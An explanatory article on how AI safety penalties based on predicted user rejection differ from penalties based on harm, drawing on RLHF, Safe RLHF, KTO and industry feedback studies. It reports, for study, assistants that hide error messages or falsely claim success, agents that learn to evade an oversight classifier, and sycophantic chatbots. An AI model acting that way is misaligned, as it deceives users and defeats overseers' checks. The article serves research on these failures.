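# Safety penalties based on predicted user rejection and on harm itself: how each generalises

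## What a penalty on predicted rejection is, and how it differs from a penalty on harm

A safety penalty is a number that developers subtract from an AI model's training score when its output counts as unsafe. They can base it on harm, meaning how much worse off the output leaves people, or on predicted rejection, meaning how likely a person is to turn the output down, whether by a thumbs-down, a complaint or a tick in a box marked "unsafe". Rejection is much easier to record, and people tend to reject what hurts them, so developers often use it as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for harm. This can fail when the model meets cases unlike those in its training, because people may accept harmful outputs or reject harmless ones.

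### Training by reward

A chatbot learns first from a large body of text and later from ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in the later stage, developers give the model a prompt, rate the responses it writes, and adjust it so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This procedure is reinforcement learning, and the rating is the reward. Researchers call the trained model a policy when they treat it as a rule for choosing responses.

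Training needs far more ratings than people could give by hand, so developers usually build a second model to supply them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides the standard method into three steps. Developers collect people's judgements of sample outputs, fit a reward model that imitates those judgements, and train the policy to produce output that the reward model scores highly.

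The judgements are often comparisons, in which a person sees two answers and picks one. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns such choices into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

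The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the result, so comparisons never determine the absolute level of the reward, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. This is a problem for a penalty, because comparisons show which of two answers people think is worse, but not whether either is bad. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by also asking crowdworkers to label each answer safe or unsafe, and they trained their scoring model so that zero marks the border between the two.

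A reward model fitted in this way is reliable, at best, on cases like those it learned from. Any difference between those cases and later ones is a distribution shift. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives an example in which a person shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup well clear of a laptop. The intended lesson is to keep liquids away from electronics, but "avoid laptops" fits the demonstrations just as well, and the difference appears only when the robot carries coffee past some other device. Even a reward that captures the right preference on familiar objects can give arbitrary scores to objects that were not in its training data.

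### One objective, two penalties

With a penalty included, the quantity that training pushes up is

score(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, R the task reward (how useful or correct the answer is), c the penalty and λ the weight that converts one into the other. Developers can fix λ in advance. Dai and colleagues let it move: they set a limit on the average cost of the model's answers, and λ rises for as long as the average is over the limit.

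Everything then depends on c. A rejection-based penalty sets

c(x, y) = the predicted probability that a person rejects y

and a harm-based penalty sets

c(x, y) = the expected harm of y

that is, the harm averaged over the ways events might turn out. "Worse off" also needs a baseline (worse off than what?), which a later section supplies.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published about the simplest working example of a penalty on predicted rejection. Its Tab model suggests code as a programmer types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. This equals 0.75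 − (1 − p), which is the objective above with a task reward of 0.75, λ equal to 1 and c equal to the probability of rejection. Rejection works well here because Cursor wants to avoid distracting the programmer with useless suggestions, and a programmer knows at once when that has happened.

Rejections can also come from people other than the user, or from a model. Dai and colleagues used paid raters, who could call an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on real conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled the users' satisfaction, using criteria it had drawn from chats that users had rated themselves. It labelled about 12% of the conversations "dissatisfied" and 5% "satisfied". In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, however, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues prefer real users to simulated ones for training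 Cursor's coding agent, arguing that simulated users unavoidably introduce modelling error.

A trained rater with a list of harms presumably makes judgments that track harm more closely than those of a user in a hurry. Still, Dai and colleagues accurately describe their cost model as capturing "human perceptions" of safety. One way to check any penalty is to ask whether it would fall if the harm stayed exactly the same but the rater could no longer see it. If it would, the penalty is based on rejection, even if it is labelled a harm penalty. By this check, many "harm" scores are predictions of disapproval. A penalty based strictly on harm is harder to obtain, because somebody has to estimate consequences, and those estimates can also be wrong.

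### Where the two agree and where they part

Output can be harmful or harmless, and people can reject it or accept it, which gives four combinations.

| | People reject it | People accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | Both penalties are high. Example: dangerous advice that the user recognises as dangerous. | Accepted harm. The rejection-based penalty is too low. Example: a false statement that the user has no means of checking. |
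| **Harmless** | Rejected harmless output. The rejection-based penalty is too high. Example: a correct answer that the user did not want to hear. | Both penalties are low. Example: an ordinary useful answer. |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells it makes little difference which penalty the developer chose. Published experiments give examples of the other two. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built a simulated booking service in which the user cannot see whether the assistant's booking went through. An assistant that reports success after a failed booking gets good feedback, at least until the user discovers the failure. For the other cell, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether users would put a heart on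 a chatbot's message. The model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal.

A small change in people's reactions can reverse the result of training. Suppose an assistant can give either a harmful or a safe answer to a question. The harmful answer sounds quick and confident and earns 0.3 more task reward. λ is 1, and users reject the safe answer 5% of the time.

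In home repair, bad advice fails while the user is still in the conversation, and users reject the harmful answer 90% of the time. The harmful answer's score minus the safe answer's is 0.3 − 0.90 + 0.05 = −0.55, so training strengthens the safe answer.

Now the assistant starts to answer questions about food supplements, where the harm shows only a month later. Users reject the harmful answer 10% of the time, so it wins by 0.3 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.25. If c instead measured harm, and the harmful answer did damage worth 0.9 in both domains while the safe one did none, the safe answer would win by 0.6 in both, regardless of the month's delay.

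Users of the supplement advice reject the harmful answer only five percentage points more often than the safe one, so λ would have to exceed 6 for the safe answer to score higher. At that weight, the penalty on every harmless answer that users dislike would also be more than six times as large. If users rejected the harmful answer less often than the safe one, raising λ would only increase the harmful answer's advantage.

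### Misprediction and decoupling

The bad result in the supplement domain could have come about in two quite different ways.

Suppose users there would reject the harmful answer 90% of the time, but the reward model, which was trained on no questions about supplements, predicts 10%. High accuracy on familiar cases does not prevent such misprediction. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports reward models with test accuracy as high as 99.5% that still produced policies with high learned reward and poor true reward. The fix is straightforward in principle, because developers can collect reactions in the new domain and retrain the model. The prediction then rises from 10% to 90%, and the safe answer again scores higher.

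Or suppose users really do reject the harmful answer only 10% of the time, as predicted. The forecast is then correct, but rejection no longer tracks harm. A change with this effect is a decoupling. Collecting more reactions from the new domain would only confirm the 10% figure.

Meta's heart-predicting model is close to a real example of a penalty on predicted rejection. Across ten versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts and the change in hearts from live users. The model forecasts people's reactions very well, although this correlation is for averages over whole versions and shows less about single answers. The researchers also found that hearts and safety were negatively correlated, so they kept a separate safety reward model in training to compensate.

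In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software and can send error messages to a place where the user never sees them. A user who takes silence for success will prefer the run with the hidden error. The paper proves that, where events fully determine what the person sees, standard training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy whose results look best to the person, given what that person believes. More data brings the reward model closer to how good the results look. Apparent and true value would match if the person knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, a case the researchers call unrealistic. They also show that a developer who knows what the person could not see and what the person believed can sometimes recover the true value. Better predictions of the person's verdict do not provide that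 knowledge.

So a more accurate predictor fixes misprediction but not decoupling, and it can even make the safety penalty worse. Suppose the reward model, trained on home repair, had learned to recognise harmful advice in general and predicted 90% rejection for the harmful supplement answer. This forecast would be badly wrong, but it would produce the penalty the developer wanted. Retraining on real reactions would correct the forecast to 10%, and the harmful answer would then score highest.

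Nobody could have known from the home-repair data whether the reward model had learned to predict harm or rejection. If users reject every harmful answer and accept every harmless one, "harmful" and "likely to be rejected" fit the labels equally well, and more examples of the same sort don't help to distinguish them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state that, in general, nobody can separate the effects of two factors that are perfectly correlated in the data. They also tested imperfect correlation, using the truthfulness and instruction-following of chatbot answers. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, reward models were right on 69.3% of new pairs like those in training and on 64.5% of pairs where the two qualities favoured different answers. With a training correlation of 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. Accuracy on the familiar pairs hardly changed, so a developer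 who tested only on those would have missed most of the damage. Telling harm from rejection requires test cases in which they disagree, and building these is a separate task.

### The penalty and the policy are two learned things

Everything above concerns the penalty. The policy trained on it is a separate model that generalises in its own way. In ordinary use, the policy answers without anyone computing the penalty.

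A correct penalty therefore does not guarantee a safe policy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that is rewarded for finding cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. The reward is correct in every maze, but a policy that heads for the corner does nearly as well in training as one that heads for the cheese. Only the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere give a training signal against corner-seeking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the share of these mazes is no larger than the shortfall from a perfect score that training tolerates, some policy can count as near-optimal and still head for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The theorem doesn't establish how often training finds such a policy, but the standard method did produce corner-seekers in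 their grid-world experiments. Similarly, a policy trained on a flawless harm-based penalty could learn to avoid rejection instead of harm, and so avoid only the harms that people notice.

Conversely, a policy trained on rejections may learn to avoid harm if people in the training domain reject everything harmful. Or it may learn neither rule and instead pursue whatever it believes its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests for this by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. The grader's preferences must conflict with the user's in this test, because a model told what the grader prefers may assume that users prefer it too.

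Which of the two matters more in a new domain depends on whether training continues there. If the home-repair assistant answers supplement questions with no further training, the penalty's value on those questions has no effect, and the outcome depends on what the policy already learned. If the developer keeps training on live conversations, as Cursor does, the harmful answer's 0.25 advantage means that training keeps pushing the policy toward that answer, even if the policy initially avoided harm.

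## How recorded rejections are turned into a penalty

A rejection-based penalty is built from a record of past rejections. Developers usually train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, on that record to predict the next rejection. What the penalty measures depends heavily on whether the record contains supervisors' vetoes, thumbs-downs or ticks in a box marked "unsafe".

### Blocking an agent in a video game

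The clearest early examples date from 2017 and involve agents (models that choose actions) learning simple games by trial and error. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent crossing a grid with lava pits. When the agent tries to step into a pit, a supervisor blocks the move, leaves the agent where it is and gives it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent receives no sign that a person intervened, so a human veto looks the same in its data as a feature of the grid.

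In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people act as the supervisor, then automated their role. They define a catastrophic action as one that the overseer "deems unacceptable under any circumstances". The definition doesn't mention damage, so the method penalises rejection by construction. At each step, the overseer sees the state of the game and the agent's proposed action. If the action is unacceptable, the overseer substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward. The software records each state, the proposed action and whether the overseer blocked it.

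After about 4.5 hours, the researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it replaced the overseer for the rest of training. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless block, they set the Blocker to block actions on fairly weak evidence of danger and accepted the resulting false alarms.

The researchers had to define their own catastrophes, because nothing that happens in an Atari game does real harm. In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker in place, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play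 well.

The penalty was much less effective without blocking. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked from causing them after the overseer left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole episode, but the agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone no longer receives the penalty, and with further training it gradually forgets to stay away. An agent that was still learning attempted the forbidden move about once every 80 episodes, but it made no attempts when learning and random choice were both switched off.

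Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare until the agent found another way after 16 million frames. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The corner looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, which is presumably why the Blocker let these deaths through. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

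This was misprediction rather than decoupling, because an overseer would have blocked a death in the corner as readily as any other, and better labels removed most of the problem. Decoupling would have required the overseer to watch the agent die and see nothing wrong, which was unlikely because the researchers had defined the catastrophe themselves and could see every one on the screen. The case also shows how misprediction can arise without any change from outside. Dying still earned points, so training pushed the agent to search for deaths that the Blocker would miss.

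Saunders and colleagues also worked out what such labels cost in human time:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier must see, and ρ is the number of observations a person must review to find each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of a little over four hours. Rejections take more human time to collect as a system gets safer. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples from an agent at that stage would have taken 110 days.

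### Thumbs, hearts and silence

Chatbot companies can avoid much of the cost of labelling because their users supply labels for free, but these labels are rare. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages receive a heart, and they raised the share to 10% in the data for their heart-predicting model. A classifier trained on such data overestimates how common the label is, so a prediction of 50% corresponds to roughly 1% in live traffic. It can still rank answers correctly, but a developer who wants a true probability of rejection has to correct for the changed share.

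A more recent account of a production system comes from Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, who describe Meta's models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained separate classifiers to predict a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a "love" reaction, written feedback, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. For each signal, the label s is 1 if the user gives it and 0 otherwise, and training minimises

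loss = −[s · log p + (1 − s) · log(1 − p)]

where p is the predicted probability. Predicting 0.9 for a thumbs-down that arrives costs 0.11, and predicting 0.9 for one that never arrives costs 2.30.

The thumbs-down label records a tap on a button. If the user doesn't tap it, the label is zero, whether they were satisfied, gave up and left, or believed a false answer.

The predicted probability of a thumbs-down could serve directly as c, but Meta didn't use it that way. Nie and colleagues concluded that their models of user signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, because a policy could exploit several biases in them. Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and wait for the final answer instead, so the classifier favours long answers over questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The balance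 of positive and negative reactions varies between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can do well by recognising the type and ignoring the quality of the answer. The classifier also relies too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

Han and colleagues had already found that rewarding predicted hearts can also reward goodbyes. In their data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. When they raised the weight on predicted hearts from 0 to 0.3 and kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, live users gave 28% more hearts, and the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

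Meta's social chat system uses the predictions more cautiously. The model writes several candidate answers to a prompt, reward models score them, and the best one is added to the examples for the next round of training if its score is high enough. (This technique is called rejection sampling, but the name doesn't refer to rejection by users.) Predictions of whether the user will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation help rank the candidates, while the main reward comes from comparisons by trained annotators. A flaw in the predictor can still favour the wrong candidate, but the policy has less opportunity to learn to exploit it.

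In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data directly as an additional reward signal. It reasonably argued that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the effect of training depends on the relative weights of all the signals, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began to withdraw the update within days. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

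Predicted rejection can also be used only to filter output, without changing the model. Cursor cites a 2022 finding by Parth Thakkar that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor's best guess is that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. Cursor wanted a more general mechanism, so it made acceptance part of the reward for its own model.

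### Training on the label itself: KTO

Developers can also skip the classifier and train the policy on the thumbs directly. The standard method is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO needs only a prompt x, an answer y and a label, "desirable" or "undesirable". It compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before training:

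r = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the copy's probability for the same answer. If r is positive, training has made the answer more likely. A baseline, z₀, measures how far the model's answers in general have drifted from the copy's. Each example then has a value:

- desirable: v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))
- undesirable: v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

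Training minimises the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D or λ_U depending on the label. The constant β controls how quickly the value v levels off.

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-down to an answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), with β = 0.1, λ_U = 1 and z₀ = 0. Before training, r is 0, so v is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5. If training makes each token about 10% less likely, r falls to about −10, v rises to 0.73 and the loss drops to 0.27. Lowering r further reduces the loss by smaller and smaller amounts.

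This levelling off happens in both directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that an example with an extreme r has almost no influence on training, so labels that clash badly with what the model has learned tend to have little effect under KTO. That is useful when the labels are mistakes, as many real ones are. But an accurate complaint about an answer that training has made much more likely also tends to have little effect, because KTO cannot distinguish it from a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the method can neglect examples that are hard to learn but necessary. Those examples may be the most important ones for a safety penalty.

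λ_D and λ_U set how much approvals and rejections count. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a λ_U of 1 and a λ_D between 10 and 15, which gives approvals equal or slightly greater total weight. For preventing toxic output, they suggest that tilting the balance toward rejections may work better.

When KTO is trained on thumbs ratings, each label records whether a user tapped thumbs up or thumbs down, with all the biases that Meta found. The original experiments mostly used weaker labels. The researchers took comparisons between two answers and marked the winner desirable and the loser undesirable. They call this assumption naive, since a good answer can lose to a better one. KTO still matched or beat the leading method for training directly on pairs, on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. This is good evidence that yes-or-no labels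 are enough to train on, but the experiments didn't test whether users' thumbs are good labels. Williams and colleagues have since used KTO with simulated user feedback, and a later section gives their results.

KTO remains in use. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on the same loss but uses feedback from running the code, so rejections come from failed programs rather than human opinion.

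### Predicting a satisfaction score

Most users never press a feedback button, so much recent work estimates how satisfied they were. Developers can turn a satisfaction score into a penalty by inverting it. On a scale from 1 to 5, for instance, c = (5 − score)/4 gives a penalty of 0 for the most satisfied users and 1 for the least satisfied.

The estimate can draw on different kinds of evidence. The evaluator in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) uses a person's earlier interactions to estimate the score that person would give an answer. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) uses what users do to infer their satisfaction with AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. In that paper, reinforcement learning trains the predictor itself, which gets a higher reward the closer its score is to the reference score.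 A stronger language model estimates the satisfaction score with and without each behaviour to find out which behaviours matter.

*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) relies even less on what the messages say. Its reward model uses numerical summaries of the messages to track how a conversation develops, and predicts the user's satisfaction as a single number. Given two conversations about accessibility support, it picked the one the user had rated higher 70.6% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a language-model judge. That is respectable for a model that doesn't use the text itself, but this kind of reward cannot detect dangerous advice.

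A satisfaction label records an estimate of somebody's opinion, so it is a less direct measure of harm than the opinion itself. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) gives an unusually clear example. Its assistant drafts an answer, predicts the user's reply, and revises the draft if a classifier labels that reply unsatisfied. The classifier counts an empty reply as satisfied and never checks the answer. The training reward includes a check on the result, such as whether submitted code passes its tests, so predicted dissatisfaction is used only to decide when to revise.

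### A separate cost model for safety

Safe RLHF, the 2023 method of Dai and colleagues, asks people about safety instead of satisfaction. Besides marking each answer safe or unsafe, raters rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The safety data train a cost model, C, with the loss

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂ · C(y₂))

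where y₁ is the answer the rater ranked as more harmful, and s is +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The comparison term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's, and the remaining terms keep zero as the border between safe and unsafe.

The policy then has to maximise average reward subject to a limit:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. The moving λ enforces it. Mathematicians call such a weight a Lagrange multiplier, and after each step it changes by the rule

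log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (E[C] + d)

with α as the step size, so λ also shrinks again once the average cost is under the limit. Dai and colleagues compared this with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the moving weight.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to stay within the limit, but they applied it to the average cost instead because the stricter version is hard to train. Low-cost answers can therefore offset a high-cost one. With d at zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 meet the limit because their average is −0.1, although the last one may be very harmful.

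After three rounds, the share of answers that raters marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. This drop is large, but crowdworkers provided both these judgments and the training labels, so it shows that the policy learned to produce text that such raters call safe.

The researchers kept 70 of about 200 candidate raters, each of whom had matched at least 90% of an answer key. Raters agreed with one another more often when asked separately about helpfulness (69.00%) and safety (66.53%) than when asked for a single overall preference (61.65%). Random answers to a two-way choice would agree 50% of the time, so the safety labels still contain a good deal of personal judgement.

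Safe RLHF is therefore an intermediate case. Its label records whether a trained reader, working from a list of 14 categories, sees a risk in the text. It doesn't measure the rater's own satisfaction or the text's consequences, which nobody observes. Some of the categories, such as "controversial topics, politics", include a lot of text that hurts no one, while a dangerous falsehood counts as unsafe only if the rater recognises it. If raters consistently miss some type of harm, the cost model will tend to score it as safe, the average cost will appear to be under the limit, and λ will shrink while the harm continues.

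## When people accept harmful output and reject harmless output

A penalty learned from people's decisions to accept or reject answers reproduces their mistakes. People can miss harm because they can't see it or because it hasn't happened yet. They can also accept harm because they enjoy the answer, because the harm falls on someone else, or because it is what they asked for. They also sometimes reject harmless answers.

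### Harm out of sight

In Lang and colleagues' software-installation example, the user judges an assistant by a log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the user may suspect a hidden failure or assume that the assistant never tried to install it. The researchers showed that when suspicion is low enough, the assistant gets a better evaluation by hiding error messages. They call this deceptive inflation, because users overrate the assistant more than they would overrate the best possible one. In another example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log, so an assistant whose user suspects failure prints long reports that the user would rather not read. They call this overjustification, because the assistant does a worse job in order to stop the user underrating it. Lang and colleagues proved that when events fully determine what the person sees, and the policies that look best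 are not the best ones, the policy that training favours must show at least one of these faults.

In other cases the person sees the whole answer, but the harm comes later. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found examples in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it ("it wasn't me"). If they had rated the draft before sending it, they would have had little reason to complain.

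The study is about what its authors call situational disempowerment. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these:

- reality distortion potential, as when Claude confirms a dubious belief
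- value judgement distortion potential, as when a user lets Claude decide who is a good person
- action distortion potential, as when a user hands over personal decisions

Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from "none" to "severe", and over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. Anthropic reports severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 of the 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025, and severe action distortion potential in about 1 in 6,000.

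The researchers studied how people felt about such conversations using 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these interactions. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than the overall rate.

When the transcript suggested that the distortion had really happened, ratings fell well below average for distorted actions and value judgements. This is partly because the classifier uses expressions of regret as one sign that the distortion happened. But users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. This result is more troubling for a rejection-based penalty, because waiting for users to judge the output later doesn't help if they never find out that the belief is false.

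The ratings are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may be for something other than the potentially disempowering part, and we don't know how the same user would have rated a less compliant reply. The users who leave ratings are also self-selected. Timing could explain some of the gap too. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and potentially disempowering conversations became more common over the same period, so more of them come from months when users gave higher ratings overall. Still, Sharma and colleagues fairly point out that if users noticed and disliked this behaviour, the ratings should show it.

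### The appeal of agreement

OpenAI's GPT-4o update, trained partly on thumbs ratings, is a well-known case of a company trusting users' approval too much. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before launch, the model had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

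Experiments with real participants give a better idea of how much agreement people want. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with one of two chatbots. One took the user's side about as often as commercial models do, and the other did so less often. Participants rated the agreeable chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

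But people don't seem to want ever more agreement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, then decided alone, with an ordinary chatbot, or with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable.

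The same experiment gives reason not to treat every agreeable answer as harmful. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than deciding alone did. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the opposite. Accuracy also improved on questions with a correct answer. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it. Apparently people got useful information from the advice despite its slant.

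These results are consistent with each other if users dislike an assistant that agrees much less than they are used to, and gain little from one that agrees more. A penalty on their disapproval would then keep a model near the ordinary level of sycophancy, which is already high, without pushing it to extremes. The GPT-4o update casts some doubt on this, because its first users seemed to like a model that was much more sycophantic than usual.

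### Harm to others and harm on request

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the other person in the quarrel can't rate the response. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, participants who talked to the agreeable chatbot were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who used the other chatbot, and rated themselves 25% more in the right. The agreeable chatbot also mentioned the other person less often. Participants only stated their intentions, and every group received advice, so the experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot left people less conciliatory than they would have been on their own.

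People without a stake in a quarrel can judge it quite differently from those involved. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but eleven AI models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The readers had also seen only the poster's side of the story, so missing information can't fully explain the models' leniency.

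Sometimes the user wants the very thing that makes an answer harmful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied praise and complaints in two collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. They used GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback and another program to score the toxicity of users' messages. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. On reading the conversations, the researchers found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing improper requests. They reproduce one case in which a user praises a "jailbroken" answer, meaning one obtained by getting round the model's safety training.

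In LMSYS, many users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks. Such praise is weak evidence of what they thought of the answer, since they gave it to get the next one. However, the overall difference in toxicity was small, and in fully annotated conversations GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on only 55% of turns when sorting them into praise, complaint and neither. LMSYS users also came to test models. In WildChat, where people mostly had everyday tasks, the requests that earned praise were the best written on average. We can't tell from the Claude ratings how common the problem is, because Sharma and colleagues' screening removes users with malicious intent.

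People can also ask for something that harms them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected Reddit discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. One user with health anxiety described asking ChatGPT for illness statistics, despite knowing that they made the anxiety worse, and complained that ChatGPT supplied them without question. Others, who were isolated or coping with trauma, deliberately sought affirmation and felt better for it. The same warm, uncritical answer may therefore harm one person and help another, and a thumbs-up from each looks identical in the data.

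### Harmless answers that people dislike

People's rejection of harmless output is easiest to see when the output is an unwelcome truth. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model. They told an "objective" version to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, told two others to be sycophantic to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. On a test of truthfulness in which a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective version scored 81.9%, the version without special instructions 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

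About 400 people then used one of the versions to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. Their ratings of the ordinary and sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly, although the two versions had differed greatly on the truthfulness test. The finished emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so worse results don't explain the objective version's low ratings. Its manner may partly explain them, and that is a real drawback for users, though a different one from being misled.

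People who firmly believe something can mistake a correct explanation for an error. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more and a less sycophantic chatbot on problem-solving tasks. One participant rated a chatbot unreliable because it had blamed overfitting (a model's tendency to memorise its training examples), while the participant still believed the problem lay elsewhere.

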